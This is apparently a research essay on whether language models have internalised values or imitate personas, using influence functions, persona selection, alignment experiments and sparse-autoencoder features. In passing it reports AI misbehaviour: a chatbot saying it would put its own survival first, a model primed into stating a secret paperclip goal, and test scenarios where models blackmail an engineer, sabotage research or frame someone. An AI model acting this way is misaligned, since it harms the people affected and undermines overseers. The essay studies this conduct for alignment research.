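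### An expectation about AI or a value

Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. A model could choose the aligned action because it has learned that AI systems usually do so in such situations, much as it might predict that a butler in a novel will be discreet. It could also choose the action because it has acquired a preference for it, and the score would fall in either case.

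An expectation explains several of the results better. After post-training, telling the ordinary model that it was an AI assistant raised its score from 35% to 41%, and from 29% to 39% on the held-out questions. In the model trained on little text about AI, the same sentence changed the scores by at most about one percentage point. So the label "AI" seems to have made the first model draw on its training text about AI. In Llama 2 7B, which Tice and colleagues tested for comparison, the sentence lowered the score from 44% to 30%, but Llama 2 was trained differently and may have learned different associations with the label.

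The aligned documents also had narrow effects. They hardly changed the models' answers on a test of the Big Five personality traits. They lowered the scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences. They did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. Models with deeply held values might have been more resistant, although nobody knows how much resistance to expect in models of this size.

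Tice and colleagues also tried two kinds of fiction: public-domain stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, and stories about a virtuous entity identified only by an artificial token. Both worked far less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. A model told that it was the entity from the second set did score better than the ordinary model, which the researchers took as some evidence that pretraining can create expectations for characters other than an AI assistant. But the models in this experiment had started from the filtered text, which lowers the score by itself, so the comparison can't show how much the stories contributed.

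The best evidence for something more like a value is the result on the held-out questions. The score fell from 40% to 6% even though no documents matched those questions, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers. But a general expectation that AI systems defer to people would produce the same result, and the questions all share a format and are all drawn from writing on AI safety. To favour a value over an expectation, the researchers would need cases in which the two would lead to different behaviour. For example, they could ask the model what some other AI would do and compare that with what it does itself.

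### Role-play without values

Whether a model can have values if it only enacts what it expects of a character is partly a conceptual question. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that it can't. They distinguish the simulator, which is the language model plus the procedure that generates text from it, from the simulacra, which are the characters it can produce. A character can convincingly seem to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, not even simulated ones. They describe this as "role-play all the way down", meaning that the simulator has no true voice behind the characters.

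Shanahan and colleagues' main illustration is the game of twenty questions. When a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, it doesn't choose one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier answers, and if the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues think the same applies to character. At any point in a conversation, many characters are compatible with what the model has written so far, and further conversation narrows the range.

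The imitation explanation also applies to self-preservation. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Human writing contains many first-person speakers who want to live and many machines that turn on humans to save themselves, so a model that continues such text will sometimes speak like either. On this view, the chatbot's statement reflects how its training text portrays people and machines under threat, and there is no further literal answer to whether the assistant wanted to live.

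"Role play with large language models" focuses on base models, meaning models before any fine-tuning, and says that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may begin to break down after fine-tuning. It also cites work by Perez and colleagues in which some forms of fine-tuning from human feedback made models express more desire for self-preservation, but argues that taking such statements literally is no less problematic in a fine-tuned model. That doesn't really resolve the difficulty, because training that rewards one character's choices in millions of conversations could leave the model much more committed to that character than it is to any one object in a guessing game.

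Shanahan and colleagues don't think role-play is harmless. An agent that can send email or spend money can harm someone even if it is only playing a part. For safety, then, how reliably the character reappears matters more than whether its values are real.

### The Assistant as a character with values

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from nearly the same view but draw a different conclusion. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They agree that it may be a mistake to attribute values to the language model itself. But they argue that we can sensibly discuss what the Assistant, which is the character users talk to, wants, just as we can discuss what a character in a story wants.

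The case for calling these values real is that we can use them to make predictions. Marks and colleagues argue that if the Assistant in Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, we can predict that it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) similarly describes the assistant as a privileged persona with stable and broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Emergent misalignment gives the idea some support. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets it as the model acquiring a character-level disposition, because the changes persist across very different contexts while the model's general abilities stay intact.

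If the Assistant is built from human characters as well as fictional machines, text that never mentions AI should be able to change it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this with stories about human helpers who never state their preferences. In some stories, the helper's body language implies that they like spreadsheet work and dislike giving emotional support, and in others it implies the reverse. After training on the first kind of story, the Assistant had a 61% probability of preferring related analytical tasks that were not in the stories, compared with 32% after the second kind. So a passage about a man dying in a desert could have affected the Assistant's attitude to its own shutdown. However, the experiment measured stated preferences, and the Assistant may have been expressing the taste of a character it resembled, without any effect on how it would do its work.

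Marks and colleagues also describe a case that shows why the Assistant's words are not always a guide to its values. When they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal, and think the model took it from stories about AI because the Assistant is an AI. Grosse and colleagues explained the paperclip plan similarly three years earlier. Someone who accepts persona selection can therefore explain a particular reply this way and still hold that the Assistant has other, more stable preferences.

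They cite Tice and colleagues as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant behave more malignly, and that descriptions of benign AI make it behave more benignly. The claim about benign AI is right, but the claim about malign AI holds only when the malign documents come late in pretraining.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers discusses quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires without deciding whether the mental states are genuine. To have them means, roughly, to behave in a way that can be interpreted as if one had beliefs and desires. He attributes them to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the abstract model. A quasi-desire found in one conversation might therefore be absent from the next, so a researcher who wanted to attribute it to "the assistant" would have to show that it recurs.

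### What should happen when the role changes

If Shanahan and colleagues are right, a model's apparent values should change with the role it plays. A model that pleads for its life as one character should accept shutdown calmly as another, and no preference of its own should appear in both roles. Even without a new role, the character could gradually become a different one over a long conversation.

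Persona selection predicts that the Assistant's preferences will stay much the same across topics and wordings while the model plays the Assistant. When a user asks for a villain, the model may simulate the Assistant writing one, in which case the Assistant's values should still affect choices the request leaves open, such as how far the villain goes. If the model simulates the villain directly, the Assistant's values should disappear. Under this account, a value could belong to the Assistant without meeting the stricter definition of an internalized value, which has to guide the model across roles.

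Some of the Assistant's preferences do appear even in text the model writes as the user. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a simple probability problem if a coin landed heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it rather than reply. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the pretrained model it was built on typically gave each side about 50%.

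A preference about how the coin lands counts against the strictest version of the role-play account for fine-tuned models, because a pure predictor of text shouldn't have one. The result doesn't show whose preference it is. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations: the language model itself has acquired the preference, the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, or the model has learned to write stories that turn out well for the Assistant.

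Fiction gives a similar result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, turned books and scripts into simulated worlds, had models play the characters, and compared each choice with what the same model did without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the default was more cautious. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is, while the model determines how far the character will go. One would expect this persistent caution if the Assistant were still present while the model played a character, but a general habit of avoiding extreme text would look the same.

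How much a role changes what a model represents as true also depends on how the model learned the role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to measure whether the models represented as true false claims that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, though the model played the part almost perfectly. When challenged, the model defended the claims just 14% of the time. A more thorough method, which trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself,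 raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time.

Emergent misalignment produced a larger shift, 0.28, but for different statements, which denied or excused historical atrocities, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The study also concerns beliefs rather than values. If values behave similarly, two assistants could express the same attitude equally fluently while one of them was only reciting it, and the influential documents might look alike for both.

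Finding a preference inside the model would not establish whether it belongs to the model or to a character the model is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that an activation direction tracking the Assistant's preferences also partly tracks those of other characters the model plays. The model apparently uses some of the same mechanisms for different characters.

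A single change of role is weak evidence for either account, because a role's effect depends on how the prompt describes it. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how 57 personal attributes, such as risk tolerance, changed the answers of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found patterns in how training had altered these effects, then reworded the prompts. In all six pairs of models they tested, the patterns from the original wording predicted the new answers significantly worse than patterns estimated from the new wording. An assistant that accepted shutdown when told to play a monk might still object if the prompt described the same monk differently.

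## Which attribution patterns would separate a value from surface matching

The same document can top an influence ranking because it shares words with the query, because it shares the query's topic, because the model is imitating a character, or because the model has internalized a value. These explanations predict different changes in the ranking when researchers change one feature of the query and keep the others fixed. Suppose an assistant talks a user out of doubling a dose of painkillers, and the most influential documents are about people looking after each other. The table lists what each explanation predicts, if it is the whole explanation.

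| Change to the query | Shared words | Shared topic | Persona imitation | Internalized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording or language | Different documents | Same documents | Same documents | Same documents |
| New topic, same value | Different documents | Documents on the new topic | Same documents, if the character suits both topics | Same documents |
| Opposite attitude, same topic | Mostly the same documents | Same documents | Documents about a colder character | Documents that show indifference |
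| New character | Mostly the same documents | Same documents | Documents about the new character | Same documents, where the role leaves a choice |
| Caring now costs something | Documents that mention the cost | Documents about the cost | Depends on what such characters do in stories | Same documents, and the model still gives the caring reply |

Changing the wording, topic or attitude can rule out the first two explanations, but a model that cares and a model playing a caring character would both pass all three tests. Only changing the character or adding a downside to caring has much chance of distinguishing them.

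Influence scores alone also can't show whether a model still cares when caring conflicts with another goal. The formula scores any text, including replies the model would never write, so the same documents could score highly for a caring reply that the model no longer chooses. Researchers would first have to sample the model's answers in such conflicts, for instance when giving honest advice means failing at a task it has been told to finish.

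### One contrast in three topics

The most direct test of topic co-occurrence is to change the topic while keeping the value. For example, one user might ask about doubling a dose of painkillers, another about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant, and a third for a command that frees disk space, where the quickest command would also delete their backups. Researchers write a caring answer and an indifferent one to each question, then calculate every document's influence contrast in favour of the caring answer.

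The invented scores below are for six documents and two models. The general model has learned something about care that applies to all three topics, while the topic-bound model has learned separate lessons about each.

| Document | General model: medical, financial, coding | Topic-bound model: medical, financial, coding |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse stays late to explain a prescription | 9, 6, 5 | 9, 3, 1 |
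| An adviser talks a client out of a bad investment | 7, 9, 6 | 1, 9, 3 |
| A programmer warns a colleague about a script | 6, 7, 9 | 3, 1, 9 |
| A leaflet on safe doses | 3, 0, 1 | 7, 0, 2 |
| A guide to index funds | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 7, 0 |
| A database manual | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 7 |

For any question the researchers traced, both models would have the same top document, with the same score. If the researchers read the nurse's story and concluded that the model cares about people, they would be right about only one of the two models.

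The rankings as wholes are very different. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of n documents using the difference d between each document's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the general model, the medical and financial ranks differ by 2, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. The medical and coding rankings correlate at 0.60, and the financial and coding rankings at 0.77. In the topic-bound model, all three correlations are −0.37. They are negative only because a third of this tiny corpus is about each topic. In a real corpus, almost no documents would be about any of these topics, and the correlations would be close to zero.

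The leaflet scores well on the topic-bound model's medical question because the contrast between the two answers retains some medical content. Subtracting one answer from the other should cancel the topic, but a caring answer about painkillers states the safe dose and an indifferent one omits it. The same thing happens with the guide and the manual. However, dose information should not favour a caring answer about backups, so a high correlation between topics counts against topic matching even when the subtraction leaves some of the topic behind.

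The choice of correlation matters more with real influence scores, which have heavy tails. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation can depend on a few extreme documents, while a rank correlation gives equal weight to millions of documents in the middle, whose scores may be mostly noise. Reporting both would be sensible, as would repeating the calculation with a contrast unrelated to values, such as British against American spelling, to see how large a correlation arises when no value is involved.

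### Tone, refusal and character

Caring answers to medical, financial and coding questions also tend to be warm, so any document that makes warm prose more likely would score well on all three. Researchers can separate warmth from care by making half of the caring answers blunt and half of the indifferent ones friendly. For example, they could compare a blunt but caring answer, "Never take more than eight of these in a day", with a friendly but indifferent one, "Great question! Take whatever feels right for you."

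In a toy model with one component for care and another for warmth, the gradient for a warm, caring answer minus a cold, indifferent one might be (2, 2), and the gradient for a blunt, caring answer minus a friendly, indifferent one would be (2, −2). A sympathy card verse with components (0, 3) scores 6 on the first contrast and −6 on the second, for an average of zero. A warning label on a solvent drum, with components (3, 0), scores 6 on both.

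A habit of refusing could also produce the correlation. The caring answers in the example all discourage the user from doing something, and many fine-tuning documents show an assistant declining requests. Adding questions where caring means helping would separate the two explanations. If a parent asks at two in the morning how much fever medicine a small child can have, the caring answer gives the dose and the indifferent one recommends consulting a professional. Documents that only favour refusal should then score positively on some questions and negatively on others.

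Imitation of a kind character is harder to rule out. One control is to compute the same contrasts for another kind character's lines, such as a nurse's in a novel, and subtract them from the assistant's. If nothing is left, the documents have the same effect on what the model writes for kind people in general. That would weaken the case that the assistant has a value of its own, but it wouldn't refute it, because a caring model might use the same representation when it writes about caring people. The more informative control is to have the assistant play a gruff or selfish character, leave one decision open, and test whether it still makes the caring choice and whether the same documents make that choice more likely.

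If a language model wrote the influential documents, researchers would also have to rule out subliminal learning, by having an unrelated model rewrite them.

### Changing the language and the word order

Grosse and colleagues translated the refusal to be shut down into Korean and Turkish. For each of four model sizes, they measured how much the ten most influential English passages influenced the translated versions. In the 810-million-parameter model, these passages had almost no influence on the translations.

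This influence also grew with model size for a second query, a simple factual statement about water, so the growth is weak evidence about values. Large models evidently share what they learn between languages, whether the subject is chemistry or reluctance to be switched off. The researchers also followed only the top ten passages, so the experiment can't show whether the rest of the ranking kept its order.

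Counting only the network's middle layers, as the researchers did for the statement about inflation, also reduces the effect of shared words. When the assistant said that it wanted to become superintelligent, the most influential passage for the upper third of the network was management advice about organisations that "survive and thrive", a phrase that also appeared in the assistant's reply. For the middle third, it was the passage about a coffee-fetching robot that disables its off switch. A researcher testing for a value could therefore check whether a correlation between topics remains when only the middle layers are counted.

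The word-order experiments exposed a limitation of the method. Influence collapsed when Grosse and colleagues reversed the passages about George Washington, and the same happened with sentences that state invented facts. The model couldn't already have known the invented facts, so familiarity can't explain the collapse there. The model seems to learn which words follow which, and much less about the reverse order.

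An influence ranking could therefore miss a value that the model has. In most conversations with an assistant, the user's need comes before the help. A story where a stranger helps someone and only afterwards finds out how desperate they were expresses much the same value, but it might have little influence on the assistant's reply because the order is reversed. Translating the queries into Korean and Turkish, which put the verb at the end of the sentence, changed the word order within each sentence, but the request for consent still came before the refusal.

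How a test changes the wording can also affect its result. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) showed this in *Select or Project?* with a fine-tuned model of about 1 billion parameters. They had another model paraphrase 988 training examples, each a question with its answer. They compared each paraphrase's gradient with those of five training examples that shared many words with it, including the original. The original had the most similar gradient 99.3% of the time. When they kept the paraphrased question but let the fine-tuned model write its own answer, the figure fell to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

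If an assistant writes a new answer to a reworded question, a completely different set of documents may rank highest, but that would be poor evidence that it lacks a value. One possible reason is that the original example had little to do with the new answer, since a model trained on billions of documents doesn't need that one. The method also compared gradients without correcting for curvature. To test the effect of wording, it is safer to paraphrase both the question and the answer, keeping the same choice and stated reasons.

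### Documents that help with a procedure

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the correlation test to mathematics in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions asked for two-step sums, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation. For every pair of questions, they correlated the two sets of 5 million scores.

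If a model finds slopes by recalling worked answers, questions with different numbers should depend on different documents, whereas if it has learned a procedure, the same documents should help with all of them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, documents' influence scores for different slope questions correlated at 0.32 on average, against 0.06 for factual questions. Consistent with a learned procedure, the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions included one that gives the formula for a slope or implements it in code. In the larger model, this was true of all 20. Answers to the factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents, but answers to the reasoning questions almost never did.

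The researchers also wrote control questions that look similar but require no reasoning. One states that the slope of a line is −22, then asks for the slope and tells the model to think step by step. Its scores correlated with those for the real slope questions at 0.05. In the larger model, control questions correlated with all the other kinds of question at between 0.05 and 0.10, a rough indication of how much correlation formatting and topic alone can produce.

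Ruis and colleagues then checked whether pairs of slope questions met a stricter standard, the highest correlation between any slope question and any question of another kind. In the larger model, this threshold was 0.30, and 138 of the 190 pairs exceeded it. For linear equations, only 34 of 190 pairs exceeded the equivalent threshold. The correlation between linear equation questions was statistically significant, but the researchers concluded that superficial features explained most of it. The model was also less reliable at solving these equations.

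Formatting had a surprisingly large effect. Two slope questions whose answers had identical steps and layout correlated at 0.89. Another two had the same steps and the same answer, but one answer had fewer line breaks, and they correlated at 0.55. Two unrelated questions, one about the chemical symbol for gold and one about the larva of a housefly, correlated at 0.63, twice the average for slopes, apparently because both answers are short and put the key word in quotation marks. Assistants often give careful advice in a standard layout, with a list of precautions and a closing suggestion to see a professional, so a study of values would have to vary the layout deliberately.

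### Applying the design to values

A version of this experiment for values would compare questions that involve the same value in different topics, instead of questions that use the same procedure with different numbers. The controls would contain caring sentences but leave the assistant no choice to make, for example by asking it to correct the spelling in a letter of condolence. This would take about as much computation as the experiment by Ruis and colleagues, who could hold the gradients of about 80 questions in memory during one pass through the documents. A pair of answers needs only one stored vector, the difference between their gradients, so one pass could cover twenty pairs of answers in each of three topics and twenty controls.

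The questions' gradients also came from the fine-tuned models, while the documents' gradients came from the models before fine-tuning. This method is somewhat closer to studying the assistant than using the pretrained model throughout, but it still leaves out the fine-tuning data.

Document scores for slope questions correlated with each other but not with scores for two-step sums, though both are simple school mathematics. Evidence of a value would have to include correlations between questions as different as one about painkillers and one about backups. Those differ more than two slope questions do, and perhaps more than slopes and sums do. If scores for a model's caring answers about medicine correlated with one another but not with scores for its caring answers about code, the model might have learned something quite general about patients but nothing about people as a whole. The result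 might also be specific to one model. When the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter models answered the same questions, their document scores correlated at just 0.02.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a more complete version of this design, with matched answers and retraining, to study grammar. They trained small models of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia sentences and tested 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each phenomenon, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for the grammatical version. They then excluded every sentence that contained the phenomenon and kept the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

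Their query combines many pairs in a way that could be useful for values. If m is the log-probability of the right sentence minus that of the wrong one, the loss for a pair is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

and its gradient is the gradient of m multiplied by −σ(−m). A pair on which the model is undecided (m = 0) gets a weight of 0.5, and one where it strongly prefers the right sentence (m = 4) gets about 0.02. In a study of care, the ranking would thus mostly reflect documents that could change the model's mind in doubtful cases. That is useful for predicting what more training would do, but if the model is already firmly caring about most things, the ranking would come largely from the exceptions.

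Dai and colleagues retrained the models from the same starting parameters without the 60,000 sentences. For all 15 phenomena and all five models, accuracy on new pairs fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test pairs lowered accuracy less, so word matching doesn't explain the effect.

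Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered the retrained model's accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, and removing another phenomenon's lowered it by a median of 0.3. When the sentences came from another phenomenon, the average loss was 2.2 points if both phenomena belonged to the same broad category, such as agreement, and 0.4 if they didn't.

For a value, researchers would hope to see nearly the opposite pattern. To test for it, they would rank documents by their influence on caring medical answers, exclude those about medicine from the ranking, remove the most influential of the rest from the training data, and retrain. The removed documents contributed to something general if the model's answers about savings and backups also became less caring, but not if only its medical answers changed. The researchers would also need to check that the model hadn't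 just become worse at answering questions, since a model that can no longer identify what a command does can't warn anyone about it.

The grammar results also count against using a theme to identify the important documents. Of the 60,000 most influential sentences for each grammatical phenomenon, at most 34% contained that phenomenon, and the share was under 19% for 14 of the 15 phenomena. In the five cases where the comparison was possible, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon hurt accuracy less than removing 60,000 influential sentences that didn't. This may be partly because many other sentences with the phenomenon stayed in the corpus. But if values work similarly, most of the documents that make a model kind might not look kind to a reader.

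### Training on advice and testing conduct

Another way to run the cross-topic test is to choose the documents by hand, train on them, and see how far the change in behaviour spreads. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their main tests put the model in fictional situations where it can reach its assigned goal only by doing something wrong. In one, it handles a company's email and learns that the employee about to decommission it is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. If the model behaves well, it usually fails at its goal and is sometimes shut down.

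The researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar situations in which an assistant declines to do the wrong thing. Then they tried the same kind of situations with replies that discuss the ethics of the choice. Finally, they used ordinary conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. There, the assistant only gives its opinion and has no tools or goals of its own.

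| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar situations, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, assistant declines and explains its ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | 3 million | 19% |

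Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations that closely resembled the tests. It also generalised better, as the model trained on advice did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on similar situations had not reduced misalignment on such held-out checks. Anthropic had used those situations to train a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors.

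The last row of the table is the best evidence against a shared topic as the explanation. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19% even though the users' dilemmas were the same, so something in the answers must have made the difference. Rewriting could also have changed their length, tone or clarity, so the moral content may not be the only cause.

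In both datasets the assistant makes the right choice every time, but training on replies that only decline reduced misalignment to 15%, while training on replies that also give reasons reduced it to about 3%. An influence contrast between a reply that accepts blackmail and one that refuses it would capture the choice but might miss the explanation that made the lesson general. Researchers could add a second contrast between two refusals that give different reasons.

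Persona imitation fits these results at least as well as an internalized value does. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the original model had treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in such stories. When they gave the AI in the sabotage test a name other than Claude, it misbehaved significantly more. If a value guided the model in every role, changing the name shouldn't have this effect. Clearly fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, much as Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents did, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In one experiment, training on the stories together with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

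Kutasov and colleagues found another sign of this when they questioned models trained on documents about the constitution. The models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. The researchers took this to mean that the models were not fully attached to the Claude persona. But models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which the researchers interpreted as partial internalization. Some of those models had trained on more documents than others, which could have improved both their recall and their behavior.

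Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience, and the measured drop from 22% to 1% is better evidence about the particular method that produced it. But Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets before they found one that worked so well, and their early attempts fit Lindsey's description. They also concede that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. Unless somebody has tested the model in other situations, a reasonable default is to expect training to change its behaviour only in situations similar to those in the training data.

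Reading a model's most influential documents may therefore be a poor way to find its values. Kutasov and colleagues did not compute influence scores, but for a reply in which the model refuses to blackmail someone, the similar situations would probably have ranked above the advice, because they share the reply's setting, its format and the choice the model makes. Their effect also generalized least. The advice changed the model's conduct most widely for its size, but it could have ranked too low for anyone to read.

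## What concept features show that documents do not

Researchers can also study a response by looking inside the model while it writes. A concept feature is a direction in a model's activations that tracks a recognisable concept. Researchers can measure its activity in the finished assistant, whereas most of the influence scores described so far came from a pretrained model. Measuring the assistant directly avoids one gap in the argument from documents to values. But someone still has to decide what a feature stands for, usually by reading a list of texts.

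### Finding, labelling and steering a feature

At any point in a network, the activations are a list of several thousand numbers, h. A direction v is another list of the same length, and the dot product v·h measures how strongly that direction is present in h.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. For care, researchers could run the model on caring and indifferent answers to the same questions, average the activations for each group, and take the difference:

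$$v = \bar h_{\text{caring}} - \bar h_{\text{indifferent}}$$

As with an influence contrast, v will include warmth and length if the caring answers are also warmer or longer.

Researchers can also train a probe, which typically estimates the probability that an answer is caring as σ(w·h + b). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training chooses the direction w and the constant b that best separate the labelled examples. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that process images, warns that probes often find features with no causal role in the model.

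Both methods require researchers to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It learns to rewrite the activations as a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding of the activations and penalises many active entries, which encourages each entry to stand for one thing. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder that turns 3,584 activations of the open model Gemma 2 9B into 16,384 features, of which typically less than 1% are active at once.

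These features come with numbers instead of names. To label one, researchers collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what those texts have in common. A language model then uses the label to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and its accuracy is the label's score.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activations h while the model runs, giving h + αv. A negative α subtracts the feature.

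If an assistant refuses to be shut down, an influence ranking might show that stories about castaways made the refusal more likely. Without knowing which texts produced it, researchers might also find that a feature labelled "survival" is active while the assistant writes its refusal, and that subtracting the feature makes the assistant agree to be shut down. The ranking is evidence about where the behaviour came from. The feature's activity is evidence about the model's state when the behaviour occurs, and the effect of subtracting it is evidence about whether changing that state can change the behaviour.

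Topic co-occurrence is a problem for features too. A feature could be active only because the conversation is about shutdown, and it would then be just as active if the assistant consented. Comparing the feature's activity in the reply that consents and the one that doesn't would help, just as subtracting influence scores helps with documents.

### Reading a theme from the top texts

Labelling a feature involves the same inference as interpreting a theme shared by influential documents. In both cases, a researcher ranks texts by a score, reads the highest-scoring ones, names what they have in common, and concludes that the name describes something in the model.

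*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the sentences that most activate a neuron can be misleading, because they can suggest different concepts in different datasets. The study used BERT, an early language model, to summarise each sentence as 768 numbers, each the output of one neuron. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In passages from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates, such as a fighter pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, they were about characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

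Each list has a clear theme, so a researcher who used only one collection could have labelled the neuron with confidence. Across four collections, however, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

The annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences ranked highest or were chosen at random. Grosse and colleagues did not use this kind of control when they asked crowdworkers to explain influential passages.

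| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, but random directions had them as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of neighbours comes top in each. Some directions tracked the same words in all four collections, but a list of top sentences is a poor way to identify them.

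An influence ranking could produce the same illusion. Similar documents tend to have similar gradients, so they tend to rank together. Searching novels might suggest a different theme for the shutdown refusal than searching forum posts would.

BERT's neurons are easier to criticize than the features found by sparse autoencoders, which were designed to separate concepts that single neurons mix together. Researchers also now test labels on new text. However, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on networks with random parameters, which have learned no concepts. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models.

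A random network still preserves a good deal of information about its input, which may be why labels for its autoencoders score almost as high as those for a trained network. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, reports that probes on a random network's activations classified text with 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained network. Autoencoders for the trained network did much better on most tests that used known concepts, but their labels scored only slightly higher. So it is likely that autoencoders do recover learned concepts and that the label score is bad at detecting them.

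Even an accurate label may fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 features that experts labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features in 18 layers of two models. The experts' notes on these features mention differences such as a preference for algebra or scientific writing. The collection focuses on grammar, so the overlap may be smaller elsewhere, but a label such as "concern for others" could easily cover several features with different effects.

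Kim and colleagues compared labels from three language models and noted that different models' labels for the same feature often contradict each other. A label can miss a pattern in spelling or in the wider context, and sometimes the feature has no coherent pattern to describe. There is no set of correct labels to settle such cases.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats a feature's label as a hypothesis to test on difficult examples, with controls that preserve details that shouldn't matter if the label is right. If a feature stands for wanting to survive, it should be active for a castaway who wants to survive as well as a computer that does, and inactive for a computer that accepts shutdown. A reader could test a theme in influential documents the same way.

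### What it takes to represent something

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property. The system must use that information to perform its task. The activations must also be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

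A successful probe establishes the information criterion. If Z is the property, the information that the activations carry about it is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

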